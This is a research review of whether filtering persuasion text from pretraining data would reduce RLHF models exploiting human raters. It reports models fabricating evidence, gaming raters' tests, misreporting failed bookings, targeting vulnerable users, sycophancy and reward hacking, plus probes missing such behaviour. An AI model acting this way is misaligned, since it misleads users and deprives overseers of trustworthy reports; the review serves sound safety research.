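# Measuring whether removing persuasion knowledge makes AI models exploit human raters less

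## What is rater exploitation, and what has persuasion knowledge to do with it?

Rater exploitation occurs when an AI model gains approval through the errors and biases of the people who judge its work, instead of through better work. Any system that learns from human ratings can do this. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the main case today, because their developers train them partly on such ratings. One proposed remedy is to remove text about persuasion and manipulation from the models' initial training data, so that they learn less about human weaknesses. Whether this would help depends on where the exploits come from, and several sources are plausible.

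### How ratings enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of general text. It gains most of its knowledge of the world, including people, during this stage. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes midtraining as a bridging stage, in which the model typically still predicts text, but the text is of higher quality or closer to the tasks that will follow. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers to sample requests.

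The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses ratings. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This takes more scores than people can provide, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, usually choices between two answers, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the human choices, without a separate reward model.

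### True, human and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward". The true reward is whether an output is good, as careful experts with no time limit would judge it. The human reward is whether an actual rater, short of time and prone to shortcuts, approves of it. The training reward is the score used in RLHF, which comes from a reward model or another proxy for the rater. Because developers derive the training reward from human judgements, it inherits their weaknesses.

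An invented example shows how the three differ. A rater has three minutes to check an answer about why a captain in a long story turned her ship around. The right answer is that a pump had failed, which the story mentions once, in passing.

| Answer | True reward | Human reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pump had failed," with a one-line explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "She feared the storm," with two real quotations about the weather | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

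The rater finds both quotations in the story, runs out of time and approves the storm answer. The reward model, trained on many similar judgements, has learned that quotations and a confident tone go with approval, so it also prefers the storm answer. RLHF then makes answers with these features more common. On a task much like this one, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted.

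Sycophancy, the best-known way to win undeserved approval, means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it to the ratings. If raters favour answers that affirm their views, the reward model will give agreement higher scores. Flattery and the padded storm answer both look like things one could learn from a book on persuasion, which is why the proposed remedy is to remove persuasion knowledge from the model.

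### The hypothesis

Persuasion knowledge is what a model has learned about how to persuade, flatter, mislead or manipulate people. Some of this knowledge is harmless, though the same textbook may teach it alongside harmful techniques. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind article, distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities.

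The argument for filtering starts with pretraining text, which describes human weaknesses and shows people exploiting them in advertisements, sales manuals and stories about swindlers. The model learns these patterns well enough that some of its answers use them. Raters, and the reward model trained on their judgments, score those answers higher than they deserve, and RLHF then makes them more frequent. Filtering out the text should leave RLHF fewer such answers to reinforce.

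Shapira and colleagues supply the mathematics for the final step. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that have some bad feature before RLHF, say agreement with a user's false belief. Let *k* be the factor by which training favours that feature. (Precisely, *k* is the average of e^(β·reward) over answers with the feature, divided by the same average over answers without it, where β is the strength of the training pressure.) If training reaches its exact optimum, their result implies that the share afterwards is

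*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *k* = 10, a feature present in 20% of answers rises to 71%, one present in 2% rises to 17%, and one that never occurs stays at zero. In this idealised picture, RLHF only reweights what the model already produces, as the hypothesis requires.

There is also evidence that much sycophancy is present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three open model families on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, which raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons. Two things limit how much this supports the hypothesis. First, the models were trained with DPO or a close relative, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so they could not find new tricks by trial and error. Second,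 scores on the social flattery benchmark jumped from 41–53% to 75–84% during supervised fine-tuning, and a filter on pretraining text would not remove the fine-tuning examples.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from five lineages and found that two behaviours, both called sycophancy, have different origins. Every base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. Giving up a correct answer because the user objects ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right.") was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. Pretraining could therefore produce the first behaviour but is unlikely to produce the second. The first behaviour need not come from text about persuasion,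 since ordinary prose is enough to teach a model that professors tend to know their subject.

### Rival accounts

Training may find the tricks by trial and error. In the classic case, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), agents that began by acting at random learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. It had no concept of an evaluator or of an evaluator's poor depth perception. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons defends a definition of deception that fits such cases. His example is a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. On his definition, behaviour is deceptive if training settled on it because it made the result look better than it was,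 whether or not the learner can model what the evaluator believes.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. A language model can try astronomically more things than a robot arm can, so it matters a good deal which ones it tries first. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and rewarded them almost entirely for shifting the belief of a juror, played by another model. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical appeal were also associated with larger belief shifts. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest tactics, so training could favour whichever successful ones were easiest to discover. This is consistent with both views, because trial and error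 selected the tactics but pretraining may have determined which were easy to discover. Some of the fabrication was not knowing deceit, because the models often failed to recognise their inventions as unsupported when the researchers asked about them.

Another possibility is that a model needs only general social understanding to exploit raters. Novels, forum quarrels and customer-service transcripts all show what pleases and convinces people, and no practical filter could remove them all. The law professor Martin Skladany wants legislators to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, but he grants in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* that an AI might uncover the same insights by looking at how people communicate. Models can also learn a surprising amount from scattered examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,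 recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short French phrases in English documents. Persuasion is far more common than French in English prose, so a model might learn it from whatever a filter missed.

An exploit may also involve no persuasion. For the programming half of their study, Wen and colleagues watched how raters checked code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave full training reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the raters devised. A model with no knowledge of flattery could learn this just as well, so a persuasion filter should not affect it. Such tasks are a useful check because if a filtered model also gets worse at gaming simple tests, the filter has probably damaged its general ability.

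All of these explanations may apply to the same model. Its flattery may come partly from pretraining text, even if its test-gaming does not come from that text at all. One overall score for exploitation would hide this difference.

### Knowledge, ability, tendency and learning speed

A filter might change what a model knows, what it can do, what it tends to do, or how fast it learns an exploit. Knowledge is the easiest to examine, for example by asking the model what anchoring is (how the first number people hear pulls their later estimates toward it) and checking the reply. Ability is whether the model can change someone's mind when told to, and tendency is how often it tries. King calls these efficacy and propensity, and describes nine studies with over 10,000 participants that measured both. The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to, so a low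 rate in ordinary use does not show that a model lacks the ability. Learning speed is the amount of feedback training needed before an exploit becomes common.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that require chaining simple skills. Models that performed every skill reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution. Adding a modest number of worked examples, enough for some attempts to succeed, led to large gains. If persuasion works similarly, removing textbooks on persuasion from the training data but leaving advertisements and courtroom speeches would be a poor filter, because the advertisements and speeches show persuasion carried out from start to finish.

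Zhang and colleagues found something like a threshold. They trained small models on arithmetic word problems and varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of story setting. With none, or 0.1%, the models' skills did not transfer to that setting after reinforcement learning. With 1% they did, even on the hardest problems. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for persuasion, because an arithmetic answer earns a reward only if it is right, whereas a slightly more flattering answer can earn a slightly higher rating. RLHF can therefore increase flattery in small steps from almost any starting point.

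A low initial tendency to reward hack also does not ensure that a model will be slow to learn it. *SimHack* (2026) studied when models began reward hacking, or collecting reward without doing the task properly, in 325 training runs on coding problems with 33 training recipes. The timing depended on the recipe and chance as well as the initial tendency, and hacking began sooner when models made more attempts per problem.

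For the hypothesis to hold, filtering must remove knowledge, and that loss must make the model learn exploits more slowly, or not at all, during feedback training. The model may still be able to persuade on request. A lower tendency to exploit raters before RLHF can lead to this result but is not enough to show it, as the formula of Shapira and colleagues illustrates. If filtering cuts the starting share of flattering answers from 20% to 2%, the filtered model ends at 17% and the unfiltered one at 71% when the training pressure is *k* = 10. At *k* = 1,000, they end at 95% and 99.6%. The filtered model's share has then risen more than the unfiltered model's, because it started lower. A filter that only delays the exploit is still worth having if developers stop training before the filtered model catches up.

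### Whether anyone has run the experiment

A search of papers and websites in December 2026 found no published experiment in which researchers removed persuasion text from pretraining data, gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same feedback training, and compared how much each exploited its raters.

Skladany has made one such proposal. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, come closer to the technical question. They filtered out text about weapons of mass destruction and suggest doing the same with research papers that describe strategies for deception and reward hacking, which might leave models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. They did not test this, and they target writing about misbehaving AI more than writing about human weakness. Rathi and Radford filtered pretraining data and tested the result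 thoroughly, but they removed medical content.

The most closely related experiments add training text, whereas the proposal would remove it. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a chat model on factual arguments about harmless topics, leaving out all 280 deceptive arguments in their source collection. The model then attempted persuasion more often without being instructed to, sometimes in favour of plainly harmful claims. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), fine-tuning on persuasive text made a model with 8 billion parameters better at changing attitudes, by about 0.3 standard deviations. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work in which training on documents that discussed a model's habit of reward hacking, without demonstrating it, could increase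 or decrease the behaviour.

These results make it credible that the text a model is trained on shapes how it treats its raters. They are weaker evidence that filtering out persuasion text would reduce exploitation, because concentrated exposure late in training can produce a behaviour that removing thinly scattered text earlier would not prevent.

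## Does training on human feedback teach models to mislead their raters?

The case for filtering out persuasion text assumes that feedback training makes exploitation worse. It can, but researchers disagree about how often it does in practice. The best-known experiment, by Wen and colleagues, measured the effect on real raters, but other researchers later found serious faults in its training method. The evidence is stronger for models trained on ordinary users' reactions, although much of it comes from simulations.

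### An experiment with paid raters

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers so they could tell when a rater approved a wrong one. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to pick one of two answers to a question about the passage and write an argument for its choice. APPS is a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

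Both models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by today's standards. The researchers first trained them to imitate sample arguments or programs, then applied RLHF. They trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests.

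Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run the code on their own test cases. The researchers had dropped careless or gullible candidates after a trial round, and they paid more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones ($3 against $1.50 on the reading task). Raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice.

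| Setting | False approval rate, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The most direct measure of exploitation here is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct. The researchers computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise, if the model learned to solve the easy questions, its remaining wrong answers would be to hard ones, and raters might accept more of those because they are harder to check. In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more often than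 if they had tossed a coin.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible raters could not have produced this result. Raters also tried at least as hard on those outputs. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

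### What the misleading answers looked like

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, its quotations were often irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, each argument defended a single answer and the inventions were more plausible. When asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics for Britain and Australia. The rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. In other cases the model quoted the passage accurately but selectively, which could fool even a rater who looked the quotation up.

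After RLHF, the programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. The programs also avoided the obvious errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its tidy structure let raters find the mistake. The post-RLHF version passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote.

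A persuasion filter might plausibly make fabricated statistics and selective quotation rarer, but not the test-gaming. This difference matters because of the faults other researchers found in the experiment.

### Training on the true reward

Any further training might make a model more convincing, whatever it was rewarded for. To test this, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which scored the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Raters then judged outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

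The comparison is fairly clean for programming, where raters even became better at knowing when to be confident. On the reading task, the control made the reward accurate but also stopped rewarding the argument, since only the choice of answer counted. The arguments were unconvincing, and many raters chose "not sure". Because good arguments earned no reward, training gave the model no incentive to write misleading ones. A better control would reward arguments too, but have experts with plenty of time judge them.

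### A failed replication

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper. They ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model and at first got the same pattern, with the training reward rising and accuracy slipping slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's model already answered B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF.

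The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. The replicators estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. A model trained under these conditions can do little except guess and then defend its guess as well as possible.

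Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the old one could not process such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward hacking had vanished in the sense that accuracy no longer fell as training reward rose.

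The replicators attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs fits that explanation poorly. When they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, yet the reward hacking did not come back. So something else in the new setup was enough to prevent it. It may have been the newer model or the new instructions, which told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word and so made invented quotations less likely to be rewarded. The replicators did not test these two changes separately. A single run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they were short of computing time.

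Other parts of the original result remain untested. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model. The lack of a human study is an important gap because a model can become more accurate while raters also approve more of its wrong answers. Nobody knows whether raters would have found the wrong answers of a model that is right 72% of the time more convincing than the ones from before training.

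They found a milder fault in the programming experiment. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense programs that are hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result is therefore more reliable than the reading result, which is in doubt. But it is also less connected to persuasion, and the reading result is the one a persuasion filter would be meant to change.

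### The original team's reply

The original team stands by its claim. In a published reply, it describes the study as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can examine it, and says that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. The team still regards the deception as unintended because nobody instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. It adds that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. It also says that the reward model wasn't given the story because people with little time can't check a long article either.

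The last point has some merit, since people do approve claims they have not checked. But the raters in the study had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The raters' limited time also doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper presented its training as standard practice and never mentioned these choices.

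Other findings depend on whether the deception was intended. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected implanted sabotage almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did no better than chance on their models. They concluded that detectors developed on implanted misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that arises naturally. If cut-off stories all but forced their model to bluff, it is a doubtful example of natural misbehaviour. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls Wen and colleagues' result "the closest prior result" and relies on the probe finding to interpret its own.

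The experiment still supports a useful claim, though a narrower one than the original. Human raters did approve the trained models' wrong outputs more often. The faults in the training code cast doubt on why this happened but don't change the measurement. The experiment shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot recognise one. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF in which both have the information they need.

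### Learning from users instead of annotators

Most RLHF uses paid annotators, but companies can also train on what their users do, such as pressing a thumbs-up button. This data is free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the dangers with simulated users, played by another language model that also gave the ratings. Micah Carroll later advised on the replication. The chatbot was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already gone through safety training. It learned over several rounds, using a method that needs only single positive or negative ratings instead of comparisons between two answers.

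The researchers built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful impulse, such as returning to drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The chatbot learned to report success, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who asked for advice were undecided about something harmful, and in the simulation they enjoyed it if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
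- In political conversations the chatbot learned to agree strongly with any view, including extreme ones.

The starting model did almost none of this outside the advice and political settings. The training method had no special means of searching for tricks and simply sampled answers at random, then reinforced those with good ratings. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is a discouraging sign for filtering out persuasion knowledge. Safety training had made the behaviour rare without removing it, and a strong enough reward made it common again, much as Shapira and colleagues' formula would suggest for a feature with a small starting share. However, a model that had never read about manipulation might have been slower to find these tricks.

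Not every therapy user would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with fewer users who did. With only 2% of users vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. The descriptions included hints that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without these hints. Telling the two groups apart earns the highest ratings, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98% and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the 2%. This behaviour would barely show in an average over all users, since the overall rate of harmful answers would be about 2% even if the chatbot misled every vulnerable user.

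Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did not detect the change, and scores were often no worse than before training. The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when this data made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking service, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot then began discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect. Exploitation also increased in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

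These results depend on how the researchers simulated the users. They chose settings in which they expected problems, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments show that models readily find and exploit weaknesses in users when they exist, but they don't measure how many real users have them.

Williams and colleagues also explain why users are easier to exploit than annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so a trick raises its ratings only if it works on annotators in general. A user reveals a good deal in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory may have much more information, so it can tailor the trick to that person. Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who badly wants permission to quit a job will rate it differently from a stranger paid to assess it. The difference between the groups is smaller when annotators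 chat with the model, because they then reveal something too. Neither users nor annotators can see everything the model did.

### Evidence from real products

Meta has published an unusually detailed test on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users give to about one message in a thousand. They used these predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety, and gave that reward zero, moderate or high weight in different versions of the chatbot. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

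At the high weight, Love reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. At the moderate weight, the changes were 9.7% and 4%. Much of the change was a sunnier tone, which people may simply have liked, so the extra Love reactions are not all exploitation. But the chatbot clearly exploited users' tendency to leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation. Because of this habit, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the high weight, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over to someone who was still typing. A persuasion filter probably would not have prevented this, because it required only a correlation in the data and no insight into human weakness.

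A better-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which turned out to be markedly sycophantic. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the sycophancy. Before a release, OpenAI also tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at the same kind of ratings, but this check is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to win ratings. The case shows that the problem occurs in real products, but because several things changed at once, it doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

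### Newer studies with real people

A search in December 2026 found no study that repeated the before-and-after measurement of false approval with human raters and working training code. The closest is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer saw only some of the information, such as the price. A language model playing the customer gave the training feedback. In one version it rated the assistant right after deciding what to buy, and in the other it first found out whether the purchase met its needs.

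Two hundred people then used the two assistants. Right after the conversation, they gave the assistant trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Once they learned what they had bought, the first rating dropped to 2.65 and the second barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. Scores for their decisions, which ranged from −1 for buying something unsuitable to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, averaged −0.16 with the first assistant and 0.43 with the second.

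An assistant that had the facts misled these people. The study therefore avoids the main objection to the reading experiment, because customers naturally lack some information when shopping and no text had to be cut off to hide it. It has a different weakness, which is that participants compared models trained in two ways but never used the model as it was before either kind of training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by the same group, made the missing comparison, but without human raters. It measured how often a shopping assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, using an AI judge to classify the claims. When the assistant's information did not cover the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% before training on immediate feedback to 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was missing, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The paper also estimated what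 the model took to be true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. It found that training had mainly made the model's claims depend less on what it took to be true, rather than confusing it about the facts.

Together, the two studies make it likely that training on immediate approval can produce a large rise in exploitation without broken code. But the feedback was simulated, and the main tactic was to say yes regardless of the facts, which a model could learn without having read any texts about persuasion.

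Real annotators may be easy to exploit. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, he secretly showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

However, inattention alone does not create an exploit, because random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer. A model can exploit raters only if their errors consistently favour one kind, such as confident or flattering answers. Random errors can still do harm indirectly. When Wu trained reward models on increasingly scrambled choices, the loss of useful signal made their scores depend more on the length of an answer. A language model trained against such a reward model could exploit this whether or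 not any person cared about length.

### What a filtering test needs first

A persuasion filter can be tested only if exploitation rises during feedback training in the unfiltered model, because otherwise the filter has nothing to reduce. Suppose false approval rises from 45% to 46% in the unfiltered model and stays at 45% in the filtered one. Even a perfect filter could prevent only that one-point rise, which is too small to detect in any affordable human study. If false approval instead rose by 24 points, as in the first reading experiment, a filter that prevented half the rise would make a 12-point difference, which is far easier to detect.

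The unfiltered model should therefore go through feedback training before anyone pays to pretrain a filtered one. Researchers need to see the training reward go up, which shows that training worked, and real raters approve more wrong outputs. They need the second result because a model can raise its training reward by exploiting the reward model in ways that people would spot at once. A copy trained on the true reward would show how much of the change comes from the flawed feedback.

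The failed replication also suggests that it matters how researchers produce the rise. Cutting the stories short would probably bring it back with the old model and code, but researchers would then be testing a filter on a model with no honest way to earn reward, and the result might not carry over to models that can find the right answer. It is safer to choose tasks in which the model has the facts and the rater, for ordinary reasons, does not, as in the shopping study. Researchers could also plant a known bias in the reward, which makes a rise likely but leaves open whether real raters share the bias.

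The kind of exploitation matters as well as the amount. If most of a rise in exploitation came from goodbyes, tangled code or always saying yes, the filter would seem useless even if it had worked against flattery and invented evidence. Researchers should read a sample of the outputs that fooled their raters and count each tactic separately before deciding that a task is suitable.

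## What has filtering pretraining data achieved so far?

Filtering has worked well for removing specialised scientific knowledge. Models trained on almost no text about a dangerous branch of biology answer questions on it much worse, but score about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. Results for behaviour are more mixed. Removing text can change what a model tends to do, but in the experiment closest to this question, adding text changed it more, and later training weakened or reversed some of the effects. Exploiting raters takes some knowledge but is mostly a matter of behaviour, so the results for behaviour are more relevant here.

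### How a filter works

Pretraining data consists of hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. One common design runs a crude test on every document and a more careful test only on those the first one flags. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter to remove text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks.

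Flagged documents could then go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be a target for removal. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled examples and removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. They illustrate the procedure with three sentences. One about Albert Camus is kept because it contains no listed term. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains one, but is kept because the classifier gives it a low score. The third begins to explain how to create a pathogen, gets a high score and is removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

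A lower threshold removes more of the target text but also more harmless text. Filtering at any threshold leaves less text, and a filtered model could do worse simply because it trained on less. To make up the difference, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, while Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who filtered out text about weapons of mass destruction, drew replacements from a larger pool.

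Developers already filter their data, though mostly for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from a new language model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Some developers of biological models go further. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells from its training data. That filter is easy to specify because a genome normally comes with the name of the organism, whereas persuasive text has no such label.

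### Removing specialised knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. For another, they used a "strong filter" that dropped every document flagged by a keyword list. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Their "weak filter" treated the pretraining data the same way, but it removed only 4.96% of the midtraining documents because it also ran a classifier on the flagged ones.

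The test was WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones scored close to chance.

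Chen and colleagues report a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would give, and the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The same calculation gives a reduction of about half for both filters in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic's 33% figure is correct, but it is large partly because the unfiltered model knew so little. A persuasion study that started from a weak model could produce equally large percentages from very small changes.

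The choice of classifier also affected the result. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on documents written by a language model. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best, scoring 0.96 out of 1, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it as a second step after the small classifier. Unexpectedly, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone did lower performance on those questions. The researchers suspect the two-step filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

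A filter can also remove single tokens and leave the rest of the document. If a memoir contains the sentence "My grandmother, who took warfarin for her heart, taught me chess," a document filter must keep or drop the whole memoir, but a token filter can remove only "warfarin." Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tested two versions of token filtering. The first leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The second also replaces those tokens with a blank marker. The first version keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the tokens left in the text.

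To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. The largest models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams. When another model graded their answers to everyday health questions, they were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect. The advantage of token filtering grew with model size.

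### Whether the knowledge comes back

A persuasion filter would help only if its effect survived further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge that filtering had removed from their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtering held up far longer than safeguards added after pretraining, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps in earlier work. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the removed knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics.

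Other work suggests that this resistance depends on how it is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents that made up 20% of the training tokens, then measured how much medical text the filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Token filtering raised this to 230,000. Interrupting pretraining every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting the removed text raised it to about 2 million.

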